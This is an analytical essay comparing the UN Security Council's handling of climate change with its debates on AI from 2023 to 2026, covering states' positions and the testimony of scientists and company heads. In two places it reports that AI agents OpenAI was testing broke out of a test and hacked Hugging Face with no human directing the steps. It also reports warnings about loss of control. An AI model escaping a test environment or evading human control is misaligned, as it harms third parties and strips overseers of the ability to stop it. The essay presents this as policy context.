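West African governments had asked the Council to act on Ebola, so it could not easily be accused of intruding on them. Some of the governments most exposed to climate change have asked too, but the Council can't give Nauru what it needs without affecting other countries' energy use. Members could also expect to finish dealing with Ebola, as they soon did, whereas a finding on the climate might stay in force for generations. And since nobody expected the Ebola finding to lead to sanctions, it had few consequences for governments.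 Lawyers had already outlined what a climate finding might lead to. Penny's paper, for instance, describes a committee with powers of inspection and the possible use of sanctions, though he says he neither advocates such measures nor expects them soon.

A determination doesn't need all of these advantages. The resolutions on terrorism and on weapons of mass destruction covered the whole world, had no end date and imposed binding duties on every state, yet both passed unanimously. As with the Ebola resolution, no permanent member saw itself as the target, and all five wanted the result. The response to COVID-19 also suggests that agreement among the permanent members matters. The pandemic had a clear beginning and caused immediate harm everywhere, but two permanent members quarrelled over it and the Council settled for weaker wording.

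On this record, the attitude of the permanent members looks decisive. The lack of a culprit, the delay before the harm and the length of the causal chain look less important, since the Council has accepted each of them in at least one determination. They still gave opponents respectable arguments and may have lost supporters votes among elected members. There are too few cases to be very confident, and HIV is a partial exception, because no permanent member was being criticised over it and the Council still made no determination. But HIV was a slow-moving threat, and the United States, which arranged the first debate, mainly wanted attention and practical measures, so it is unclear whether anyone sought more.

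Being a target must also mean more than facing possible sanctions, since any permanent member could veto those. The United States threatened a veto in 2020 and Russia cast one in 2021, both against texts without sanctions. Either government could block a determination without thinking it would be unlawful.

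## What has the Council done about climate change without a general resolution?

Russia vetoed a general resolution on climate change in 2021, but the Council could still mention the subject in resolutions on particular countries. It had done so since 2017, sometimes with the votes of Russia, China and India. These clauses mostly ask for analysis of how droughts, floods and similar dangers affect a conflict the Council is already dealing with. The Council kept most of them after the veto. Since 2025, the United States, which voted for the 2021 draft, has been trying to remove the words "climate change".

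### The Lake Chad resolution

Cameroon, Chad, Niger and Nigeria meet at Lake Chad, where the armed group Boko Haram began an uprising in 2009. UN Security Council members visited the four countries in early March 2017 and unanimously adopted *Resolution 2349* on 31 March. Most of it concerns terrorism, human rights and humanitarian aid. In paragraph 26, the Council recognised "the adverse effects of climate change and ecological changes among other factors" on the region's stability, for example through drought, desertification and food shortages, and said that governments and the UN needed "adequate risk assessments and risk management strategies" for these dangers.

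The Council was less tentative here than in its 2011 statement, but it wrote of the region's "stability" and used the word "threat" only for terrorism. The clause also asks for very little, with no deadline or funding, and leaves governments and UN staff to decide what counts as an adequate assessment.

The Council had already listed adapting to climate change among West Africa's development challenges in a 2009 presidential statement, quoted by Security Council Report. The connection with stability was new in 2017.

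Russia and China both voted for the resolution. In the official record, the UN Security Council's *7911th meeting* (2017), the Russian representative said he voted for it because consensus in the Council was important and the region's own representatives had accepted the language. He thought the resolution should have described the fighting as counter-terrorism, not as a conflict, and should have blamed foreign interference in Libya. He also said the British had rushed the text because their presidency was ending. China's representative spoke mainly about helping the region fight terrorism, and neither he nor his Russian counterpart mentioned paragraph 26.

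The encroachment objection would have been hard to make here, because Boko Haram was plainly the Council's business. Cameroon's representative, speaking for all four countries, welcomed the resolution, and Egypt's representative said that African members had negotiated substantial changes to it with those countries. Voting against the text over one paragraph in more than thirty would have looked like refusing to help the four countries. Russia was comfortable enough with the resolution to draw on it for its own Sahel text in December 2021, according to Security Council Report.

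### From Lake Chad to the peace missions

The Council soon expressed the same concern about West Africa and the Sahel in a presidential statement, which covered 26 countries according to Climate Home News' *Climate change affecting stability across West Africa and Sahel*. Russia and China must have agreed to this statement too.

In 2018 the Council began to put climate language into the resolutions that set the mandates of peace operations. The Irish think tank IIEA lists Somalia, Mali and Darfur among the early cases. The clauses tend to follow the Lake Chad model, encouraging the UN and the host government to assess and manage the risks. In Somalia the Council also asked the Secretary-General for updates on programmes that dealt with climate change.

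Members that disliked climate language often voted for resolutions containing it. When the Council renewed the Mali mission in June 2022, Brazil's representative said that a direct link between climate change and violence did not fit the actual causes of the war, and India's objected to any "artificial link" without a firm scientific basis. Both voted in favour. Security Council Report explains that permanent members are reluctant to veto a peace operation over a clause that is not fundamental to it, and that sceptical elected members seem to reason in the same way. Supporters could therefore add climate language to texts that nearly all members wanted. The 2021 draft dealt only with climate change, so members could oppose it without putting a peace operation at risk.

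### Counting references before and after the veto

Security Council Report, which tracked the resolutions and presidential statements that mention "climate change" by name, counted four such presidential statements in 2021 and only one in 2022, the year after the veto. Most mission mandates, however, kept the climate language they already had.

The difference comes largely from the voting rules. Any one of the fifteen members can block a presidential statement, and blocking one does not endanger a mission. In 2022 the Council failed to agree on statements about its offices in West Africa and Central Africa, and about cooperation with the African Union, mainly because of climate wording similar to what members had accepted the year before. India in particular resisted the wording in the first two cases, according to Security Council Report's *Climate and Security* (2022). China drafted the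 one statement that passed, on peace and security in Africa, and seems to have included climate change because the Council's African members wanted it. Some members still insisted on "stability" and "food security" where others had wanted "security".

The veto may have caused the fall from four to one. De Coning and Krampe had warned that the vote might harden the opponents' position, and India did become more assertive. But Brazil, another sceptic, also joined the Council in January 2022, and one year on each side is too little to separate these causes.

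A count of words also misses changes in what the Council asked for, including two made in 2022 to mandates that already mentioned climate change. In March the United States, which drafts the Council's texts on South Sudan as its "penholder", gave the mission there the new task of carrying out "gender-sensitive risk assessments on the adverse effects of climate change". The previous mandate had mentioned climate change only in its preamble. Brazil, China, India and Russia kept out a further clause on helping to prevent extreme weather from worsening communal violence. In October the Somalia mission's mandate lost its request for updates from the Secretary-General but still mentioned climate change.

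The Council has also addressed climate-related risks without mentioning climate change. Norway wanted the UN mission in Afghanistan to report on climate-related security risks, but Brazil and India objected. The United Arab Emirates suggested the word "drought" instead, and the Council adopted a resolution with that wording, so the mission still had to report on much the same problem.

*Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026), from the Danish Institute for International Studies, finds climate and security concerns reflected in eleven missions. The earlier figures are counts of texts, not missions, so comparing them with this one cannot show growth or decline. But the finding suggests that the language was still fairly common four years after the veto.

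### Experts, advisers and pledges

UN staff and sympathetic governments have also built arrangements that do not need the Council's approval. The UN set up the Climate Security Mechanism in 2018 at Sweden's prompting. The UN's political department, development programme and environment programme run it jointly, and the peacekeeping department joined them in 2022. Its job is to help the rest of the UN identify climate-related risks and plan for them.

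The second arrangement is an informal expert group of Council members, which Germany started in 2020. Because it is voluntary, the Council's formal procedures do not bind it. The group met three times in 2021 and six times in 2022. Four of the 2022 meetings, on Iraq, Mali, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and West Africa, took place about a month before the relevant mandate was due for renewal, so that members could use the information in their negotiations. Senior UN officials from each place briefed the group at these meetings. The group was still active in 2025, when it discussed Afghanistan, Haiti and Libya, among others.

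Some governments have also jointly pledged to raise the subject systematically while they are on the Council. Security Council Report's *Climate, Peace and Security* (2025) lists nine members that supported the pledges that year: Denmark, France, Greece, Guyana, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Only France and the United Kingdom were permanent members. Before meetings on Yemen, South Sudan and other subjects, the nine delivered joint statements on how climate change affected the situation under discussion.

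Climate advisers in the missions themselves have been harder to provide, and in 2021 only the mission in Somalia had one. De Coning and Krampe proposed that governments pay the Climate Security Mechanism for these posts rather than fund each mission separately, so that it could send advisers where they were most needed. This would also avoid a fight over budgets in the Council, but the work would depend on donors.

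### Did the missions do anything differently?

At first the Lake Chad clause seems to have had little effect. In September 2017 Sweden's ambassador, Olof Skoog, complained that the Secretary-General's report on the region did not follow up on it, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. By June 2021 Security Council Report saw progress in the missions' efforts, but called them uneven and short of resources. After the 2022 vote on South Sudan, China's representative said that the mission there should get no extra staff or money for what he called an "inappropriate mandate".

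Some evidence suggests that the missions' work changed. De Coning and Krampe credit the Climate Security Mechanism with improving the evidence on climate risks and spreading good practice within the UN, though they work in this field and are hardly neutral. The briefings to the expert group also gave senior mission officials a reason to follow the subject, because members would ask about it shortly before renewing the mandate.

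Renewable energy is a less convincing example, because the Council was mostly supporting something already under way. In 2022 the Council endorsed wider use of renewable energy in the mandates for Mali and for the African Union's mission in Somalia, but the UN had already been trying to reduce its missions' environmental damage under a strategy that began in 2016.

The clauses have thus probably changed what some missions study and report, but it is much less clear that they have prevented any violence. Security Council Report suggests that managing climate risk could mean agreeing on herding routes that avoid farms, or mediating between groups that compete for shrinking resources. Both are sensible work for a peace mission, but a mission could do them without a climate clause, so the clause's own effect is hard to measure.

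Lack of money has since become a bigger obstacle than the wording of mandates. In April 2026 the mission in South Sudan had 8,989 troops out of an authorised 17,000, and cuts had reduced its capacity for early warning. A mission in that position is unlikely to give much attention to climate assessments, even if its mandate includes them.

### The United States changes sides

Under President Biden, the United States did a lot to spread climate language. According to Climate Diplomacy, it told other Council members in March 2021 that it wanted to join the Group of Friends on Climate and Security, made up of supportive states. A year later it wrote the new climate task for South Sudan, over the objections of several members.

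In April 2025, under President Trump, the United States circulated a draft resolution for the UN Mission in South Sudan that replaced "climate change" with "environmental change" or "natural disasters". ISS Today's *Was South Sudan a Test for Shaping U.S. Peace Operations Policy?* attributes this to the administration's domestic policy. Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2025) describes strong opposition from European members, Panama and South Korea. Algeria, Guyana, Sierra Leone and Somalia also objected. The United States gave way, and the resolution the Council adopted in May kept the earlier climate wording.

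The Americans tried again in 2026 and succeeded. According to Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2026), European members and others asked them to restore "climate change", but they kept "environmental change, flooding and drought". They restored several other deleted passages, including references to advisers on protecting women and children. The Council adopted the text on 30 April with thirteen votes in favour and abstentions from China and Russia.

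So the governments that had asked for the climate wording voted for a resolution without it. They had more urgent things to bargain over, because the United States had also proposed cutting the troop ceiling to 7,000 before settling on 12,500. Four of the nine governments that had supported the joint pledges in 2025 had also left the Council by then. But the main reason was probably that nobody wanted to lose a peace mission over a phrase, which was also why Brazil and India had accepted climate language in the Mali mandate. This reluctance favoured the penholder's position, whether the penholder wanted to keep climate language or, as in this case, remove it.

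Losing the reference to climate change may make little practical difference in South Sudan, since the text still mentions floods and droughts. The Danish institute recommends naming such concrete risks instead of "climate change" where this would win wider support. But a mission that looks at this year's flood without considering the climate has less reason to ask whether floods will become more frequent. Drafters also copy earlier texts, so a phrase dropped from one mandate is easier to leave out of the next.

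One mandate does not establish a policy, but other evidence also suggests one. At a November 2025 Council meeting on climate and security, the American representative said the UN should go "back to basics", according to the United Nations' *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict*. That month, Security Council Report listed the United States with China and Russia as permanent members with "strong reservations" about the Council's work on the subject.

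The American position is also mainly about climate policy rather than the Council. The United States has opposed climate texts even in the General Assembly, where opponents of a Council role have always said the subject belongs. In May 2026 the Assembly voted 141 to 8 to endorse an opinion by the International Court of Justice on states' climate obligations. The Associated Press' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts* (2026) reports that the United States voted against, after pressing other governments to have the text withdrawn. In July it voted against an Assembly declaration on cities, partly because of what its representative called "deeply flawed references to climate change", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026). These votes are therefore weak evidence of what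 the United States would do on another subject.

China has moved somewhat in the other direction. Its representative told the November 2025 meeting that the Council could analyse climate and security "on a case-by-case basis" in conflicts already on its agenda. The Danish institute thinks China has been more willing to acknowledge climate risks when African governments raise them. Russia still said that the link between climate and security lacked scientific support.

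### What country resolutions cannot do

Country resolutions let the Council request analysis and reports, and give a mission a reason to employ someone who understands the subject. This is close to what the 2021 draft would have provided, but supporters have to win it separately for each mission. It is also temporary, since members renegotiate the wording of the South Sudan mandate every year and a clause ends when its mission closes.

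This approach does nothing for places that are not on the Council's agenda. Tuvalu may lose much of its land to the sea, but it has no war and no peace mission, so members have no mandate to add a paragraph to. The request for "contextual information" in the 2011 statement also left out such places.

The Council also cannot use these clauses to create a general duty. It told the governments around Lake Chad that they needed better risk assessments, but it said nothing to the large emitters about their emissions. This is largely why China and Russia could accept the clause. Similarly, if the Council dealt with AI only country by country, it could ask a mission to report on AI in one war, but it would not be setting rules for the states where companies develop AI.

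## What have states said about AI in the Security Council since 2023?

The Council has met on AI more often than it had met on climate change at the same stage. Its first two climate debates were four years apart, but it held four formal meetings on AI between July 2023 and September 2026. Russia spoke about AI again in open debates in October and November 2026. However, members have agreed on less about AI. The second climate debate produced a presidential statement, but the Council does not seem to have adopted any text devoted to AI.

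### The first three meetings

The United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, as it had convened the first on climate change in 2007. The official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), gives the meeting's title as "opportunities and risks for international peace and security". Members adopted the agenda without a vote and invited Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and the researcher Yi Zeng to brief them. Unlike the climate debates, the meeting was framed around opportunities as well as risks, so a government that did not want to treat AI as a danger could talk about its uses in peacekeeping.

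The United States convened the second meeting, on 19 December 2024, and its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired it. According to an unofficial transcript that the United Nations made with speech-recognition software, he said that AI, if misused, can pose "tremendous threats" to the peace and security the Council must uphold. He mentioned cyberattacks that are harder to trace, governments that spy on journalists and dissidents, and weapons whose algorithms malfunction and accidentally start a conflict. He wanted "rules of the road", but the first ones he described were voluntary safety promises by American companies and a voluntary code of conduct for developers from the G7 group of rich democracies.

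Speakers at that meeting disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Secretary-General António Guterres said that every moment of delay in setting up international guardrails increased the risk for everyone. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, saw no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, and predicted that superintelligent systems would "do our bidding". He had an interest in the question, because Meta gave its models away and he asked governments not to hinder open models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University thought much about the scale of the risks was still unknown, and proposed an international network of research centres. A government could therefore have called the science of AI risk unsettled in 2024 with more justification than China, India and Russia had when they said much the same about climate and security in 2021.

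President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea chaired an open debate on AI on 24 September 2025, the main event of his country's Council presidency that month. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the questions in South Korea's concept note. One was which risks of misuse were most immediate and how the Council could address them "through its tools and mandates". Those tools include sanctions, but the other questions concerned peace operations, early warning, good practice and support for existing UN initiatives, so South Korea was probably not inviting members to discuss coercion.

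Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, briefed the Council at that debate. According to the transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025), he warned that a few companies or countries could gain too much power, that malicious users could get help with biological or chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. He wanted governments to plan for loss of control even if it was unlikely, and he called for technology to verify international agreements, since countries might not trust one another to keep them. According to the United Nations summary, David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, expected the world to be "flooded with super-powerful AI" and said resilience was the only way forward.

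By then, Security Council Report found broad agreement among members that AI could do a great deal of good but was also "a potential threat to international peace and security if misused". This is close to the phrase the British had hoped to hear about climate change in 2007. Members still disagreed about what the Council should do. Some wanted it to follow the technology to anticipate threats, while others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russia in particular worried that the Council would pre-empt two of those forums, a working group on the security of information technology and a group of experts on autonomous weapons.

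### A joint statement by four members

Council members have also discussed AI at Arria-formula meetings, which are informal and can be hosted by any member. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one on hate speech and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea organised another in April 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Council held an "informal interactive dialogue" on AI on 2 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026).

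None of these meetings seems to have led to a presidential statement or draft resolution on AI. Security Council Report's account of the Council's work up to September 2025 lists only meetings, and the AI resolutions it mentions were adopted by the General Assembly. The Center on International Cooperation writes that the Council has "issued statements" on AI, but it may mean statements by groups of members, or texts on wider subjects that refer to AI.

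On 31 December 2025, the last day of its two-year term, Slovenia issued the clearest example of a group statement, with the support of Denmark, France and Greece. The four states recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security, promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate", and said that the use of AI must comply with international law. According to the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, they also described AI as an "enabler" of cyber, information and other threats. That resembles the description of climate change as a threat multiplier.

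The four states took no position on how to govern AI, and the Stimson Center attributes their caution to disagreement among UN members about whether the Council should have any role in governing it. Even so, only four of the Council's fifteen members joined the statement. All four had also backed that year's joint pledges on climate and security, but five other supporters of those pledges, including the United Kingdom and South Korea, did not join the statement. Slovenia may only have been short of time, but agreement among four close European partners is weak evidence of what the whole Council would accept.

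### Warnings from scientists and companies

France called the fourth formal meeting, held on 23 September 2026 while heads of government were in New York for the General Assembly. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The meeting took place two months after AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

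France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. This is a cautious argument, since the Council has dealt with chemical and biological weapons for decades and France could defend the meeting without having to show that a machine might escape human control.

Bengio spoke again, this time as co-chair of a scientific panel on AI that the Assembly had created in 2025. He told members that the Council "faces an unprecedented threat", one that no member would choose and none could contain alone, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He called the dangers "real and imminent", whereas the Council's 2011 statement on climate change had treated the danger as uncertain and distant. But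 he was a guest, and his description has no more legal effect than Ban Ki-moon's similar one had in 2011.

Bengio's proposals were much milder than his diagnosis. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote systems that are safe by design (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also wanted governments to license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Licensing would bind companies, but states could introduce it through their own laws or a treaty.

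Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. He warned about the use of AI to develop biological weapons and a loss of control if the technology advanced faster than its developers could handle. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), he also asked for common testing standards, better ways to evaluate models and verify the results, and international reporting of serious incidents.

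According to the Hungarian news site 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait, milyen veszélyeket rejtenek* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged extraordinary caution. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people could monitor them and keep them safe. He wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another. He also said "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was the third executive to speak.

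Company heads rarely gain by calling their own products dangerous, so their warnings carry some weight, but common standards may also suit large firms that can afford to meet them. The executives asked governments to cooperate, but press reports of the meeting mention no request for a determination under Article 39.

### The United States and China

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States. Repeating what President Trump had told the Assembly the day before, he said that his country "totally rejects" any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence" ("superintelligence" is the administration's term for AI). He said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures. He added that America's representatives would legislate for Americans and that other governments should do the same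 for their own people (News, *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*, 2026).

Kratsios warned against dialogue drifting towards global governance "in this forum and in others", so his objection had little to do with how the Charter divides work between UN bodies. Moving the subject to the General Assembly would not resolve it. He could accept cooperation that consisted mainly of sharing good practice. Around the same time, the United States also agreed with China on a narrow arrangement for AI incidents.

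He gave one reason that does not depend on dislike of international bodies. According to 444, he said governments cannot effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand. This is a fair warning against detailed rules, which could soon be out of date. But it is a weak answer to Bengio and Altman, who were largely asking for incident reports and common measurements, which would help governments understand the technology. Similarly, opponents of the 2021 climate draft complained of poor evidence but rejected a report that might have improved it.

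Fu Cong, China's ambassador, took nearly the opposite position. He wanted governments to form a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, with technical standards, emergency plans and institutions to protect international peace and security, according to the Russian technology site CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly. He also said that large technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

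As reported, Fu called for global governance of AI but did not propose that the Security Council provide it. He also wanted the system to rest on consensus, while the Council can bind all states with nine votes. China could support a treaty or a new UN agency on AI and still vote against a determination that AI is a threat to the peace without contradicting itself.

Governments that favoured international rules did not necessarily want the Council to make them. Barrot urged states to draw up common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

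### Russia's old arguments and its new ones

Alexander Repkin, Russia's deputy ambassador, spoke most directly about whether AI belongs in the Council. He said that Russia had no objection in principle to multilateral dialogue on AI, including its military use and its consequences for peace and security, as long as the dialogue was inclusive, between governments and by consensus. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports his speech at length, and most of his points resemble arguments made in the climate debates.

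| Objection | On climate change | Repkin on AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Other forums already deal with it | The Assembly, the Economic and Social Council and the UNFCCC (Group of 77, 2007); the UNFCCC (China, India and Russia, 2021) | The experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva and the UN's new mechanism on cybersecurity |
| The Council is unrepresentative | Group of 77 and China, 2007; India, 2021 | Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to be heard |
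| The Council lacks expertise | China, 2007; Russia, 2021 | AI is complex and belongs in specialised forums |
| Western states are acting in their own interest | They shift responsibility onto developing countries (Russia, 2021) | They want to secure their lead in AI |
| The approach is one-sided | The draft makes an "automatic connection" with security (Russia, 2021) | France's concept note deals only with risks |
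| Developing countries' needs come first | Money and technology (Group of 77, 2007); climate finance (India, 2021) | Fair access to AI for all states |
| The evidence is weak | China, India and Russia, 2021 | No such argument reported |
| Coercion may follow | India and Russia, 2021 | No such argument reported |

Repkin's argument about other forums repeats the encroachment objection of 2007, but it fits AI less well than it fit climate change. The UNFCCC covers climate policy as a whole, while the two forums Repkin named cover only parts of AI. He wanted the cybersecurity mechanism to discuss attacks carried out with AI, and the experts in Geneva to discuss military uses. Neither is an obvious place to discuss a company losing control of a civilian model, which was a large part of what France wanted the Council to consider.

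The Assembly's scientific panel and its annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance come closer. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and present a yearly report to the dialogue. But both were barely a year old when Repkin spoke, and their terms provide for assessment and discussion. A government could reasonably say that the Council should give them time, but not that states had already agreed on binding rules elsewhere, as the Group of 77 said about the climate.

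Repkin had a stronger argument when he said it would be unwise to undermine the work of the Geneva experts. Earlier that month they had adopted a report by consensus, with a working definition of autonomous weapons, shared views on how international law applies to them, and ways to ensure human control. A Council text on the same weapons might well have reopened points that governments had just settled, but a text on other AI risks would not have.

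His complaint about representation is true of the Council in general, but his conclusion is more doubtful. He said Western states might use their predominance there to impose a selfish approach on everyone else, but Russia and China can each veto any resolution. He also criticised Western governments for holding closed summits on the responsible military use of AI without most developing countries. Their exclusion would be an argument for bringing the subject to the UN, though not necessarily to the Council.

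The two objections Repkin left out matter more than the ones he repeated. He did not dispute that AI is dangerous. He said it "certainly" carries risks, which states should reduce mainly through human control that each arranges domestically. He also did not mention sanctions or Chapter VII, but he had less reason to, because nobody had put a draft text before the Council. In 2021 Russia raised coercion only after a draft existed, and it might well do so again if a sponsor circulated one on AI.

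In October 2026, at an open debate on new technologies and maritime security, Russian ambassador Vasily Nebenzia came closer to addressing whether AI could be declared a threat to the peace. He said that technical progress is neither good nor bad in itself and becomes a source of risk or threat to international peace and security only in the wrong hands. According to mosregtoday.ru's *Небензя*, which relays the news agency TASS, he also saw no convincing reason for preventive limits or bans on military AI, because international law already applies to it in full.

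Nebenzia's position would rule out a finding that AI itself is a threat to the peace. It would allow a finding about particular users, such as terrorists, which is the approach Russia accepted for weapons of mass destruction in resolution 1540. It does not address the danger Bengio and Amodei had described a few weeks earlier, that an AI system could do harm without a malicious user. The position also protects Russia's freedom to develop military AI, which is probably part of why Russia holds it.

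Nebenzia was less combative at another open debate, on 25 November, about conflict resolution in an era of technological change. According to TASS, he said that the UN Charter and international law remained as relevant as ever, and that no form of AI could replace people in building trust between the parties to a conflict. Few governments would disagree. Nobody appears to have proposed a text on AI at either debate.

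### Who changed sides?

The permanent members' positions on AI are only partly what their record on climate change would lead one to expect.

| | On climate change | On AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Convened the first debate in 2007 and supported the 2021 draft | Convened the first meeting in 2023; wants governments to oversee companies |
| France | Supported the 2021 draft but feared the effect of a veto | Convened the 2026 meeting; argues that AI risks fall within the Council's purview |
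| United States | Threatened a veto in 2020, voted in favour in 2021, and has tried to remove climate wording since 2025 | Convened the 2024 meeting and called for common rules; rejected global governance in 2026 |
| China | Called it a development issue and abstained in 2021; accepts case-by-case discussion | Calls for global governance by consensus |
| Russia | Vetoed the 2021 draft; prefers other forums and accepts some regional references | Prefers other forums; denies that technology is a threat in itself |

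The United Kingdom, France and Russia have behaved much as they did on climate change. The United States changed sides on both subjects when Trump replaced Biden. Blinken sought a collective response to AI in December 2024, but in 2026 Kratsios told the Council that dialogue must not turn into governance. American policy could change again under another president, so Kratsios's speech is good evidence of the current administration's position but much weaker evidence of the next one's.

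The Trump administration's reasons differ somewhat between the two issues. It disputes climate policy itself and avoids the words "climate change", but it accepts that AI is powerful and wants the United States to stay ahead. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else, and that he intended to keep it there. That aim gives his government a direct interest in preventing an international finding that might slow American companies down.

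China has moved towards calling for international action. It regards the UNFCCC as the right forum for the climate, but AI has no comparable treaty, so China can call for new institutions without contradicting itself. It has also repeated a complaint from the climate debates, that rich countries look after themselves at the expense of developing ones. In 2021 the complaint was about broken promises on climate finance, and in 2026 it was about access to technology.

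### What developing countries say about access

Many developing countries fear being left behind on AI. The Stimson Center calls this a recurring theme of the 2025 debate, and Security Council Report found the Council's African members particularly vocal about the digital divide. Lee warned of a "silicon curtain" between countries with the technology and those without it. A year earlier, Guterres had told the Council that a world of AI "haves and have nots" would be permanently unstable.

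Guterres treated unequal access to AI as a danger to peace in its own right, which complicates any finding that AI is a threat to the peace. Bengio and Amodei want tighter control of the most capable systems. A government without such systems may suspect that controls will keep them in American and Chinese hands, much as some developing countries suspected that climate measures would hold back their industry. Wider access and tighter control can be reconciled, for example by sharing useful models widely while restricting help with biological weapons. But sponsors of a Council text would have to specify how, and they could not do so just by warning about loss of control.

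The Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement wrote to protest before the first climate debate in 2007, but no comparable letter appears in accounts of the AI meetings. In 2026 Russia argued, largely on developing countries' behalf, that the Council is unrepresentative. Those countries' interest in AI is growing. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 speakers in the Assembly's general debate that year mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

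Russia tried to turn the concern about access into a resolution. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, adopted a Russian text on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-authored it. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the sponsors called for wider access to AI for developing countries, said that a few companies and states must not monopolise it, and wrote that human rights deserve protection throughout an AI system's life. They expressly excluded military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

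By choosing this committee and leaving out military uses, Russia treated AI as a development issue, as the Group of 77 had treated climate change. Dmitry Chumakov, another Russian deputy ambassador, said Western states had been unwilling to accept even a simple and direct text, and their main objections concerned technology exchange and development assistance. His account is partisan, and Western governments may have had other reasons, including who sponsored the text.

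The text passed, a modest success for Russia, but 99 of the 178 states that voted opposed it or abstained, even though most developing countries want wider access to AI. Repkin had insisted in September that discussion of AI must rest on consensus, yet two months later his own government put the text to a vote. The vote is weak evidence of how states would respond to a Council finding on AI, because the text dealt with neither security nor the Council. But it suggests that moving AI to a more inclusive forum, as Russia recommends, would not by itself produce agreement.

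## Is AI easier or harder than climate change to call a threat to the peace?

AI is probably easier than climate change to describe as a threat to the peace, but harder to win a vote on. The companies that build the most capable systems are easy to identify, and some of the dangers could reach another country quickly. But most of those companies are American or Chinese, and the United States and China can each veto a finding.

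The argument for expecting failure starts from the climate record and runs as follows:

1. The Council never called climate change a threat to the peace because no single party is responsible for it, much of the harm lies in the future, and emissions lead to violence only through a long chain of causes.
2. AI has the same features.
3. The Council will therefore not call AI a threat to the peace either.

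The first premise is doubtful, since the Council has accepted each of these features in at least one determination, and the attitude of the permanent members seems to have mattered more. Still, the features gave opponents respectable arguments, which they could use again if the second premise were true. That premise is true of only some dangers from AI. The argument also ignores that climate change and AI differ in which other forums exist for them and in whom a finding would burden.

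### A few companies in two countries

Nearly every economy emits greenhouse gases, but very few organisations can build the most capable AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), set up by the General Assembly, said in its Preliminary Report of July 2026 that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced over 90 per cent of these models.

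It is much easier to say who would have to do what about AI than about climate change. Penny had to argue that the Council could require every state to cut emissions without first tracing one country's gases to a particular flood. If members worried about the most capable AI systems, they could concentrate on the few governments whose companies build them. Those governments would have to regulate the companies, because the Council's decisions bind states.

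However, the list of possible culprits is getting longer. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that these developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse after release, and it mentions such models from Europe, the United Arab Emirates and Russia as well as China. If someone used one of these models to attack a hospital, investigators might not find the attacker, and no company could have switched the model off.

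It is also unclear who is to blame when nobody intended the harm. The panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its main example is this summer's breach of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, by agents (AI systems that can plan and carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing. The panel reports that no human directed the individual steps.

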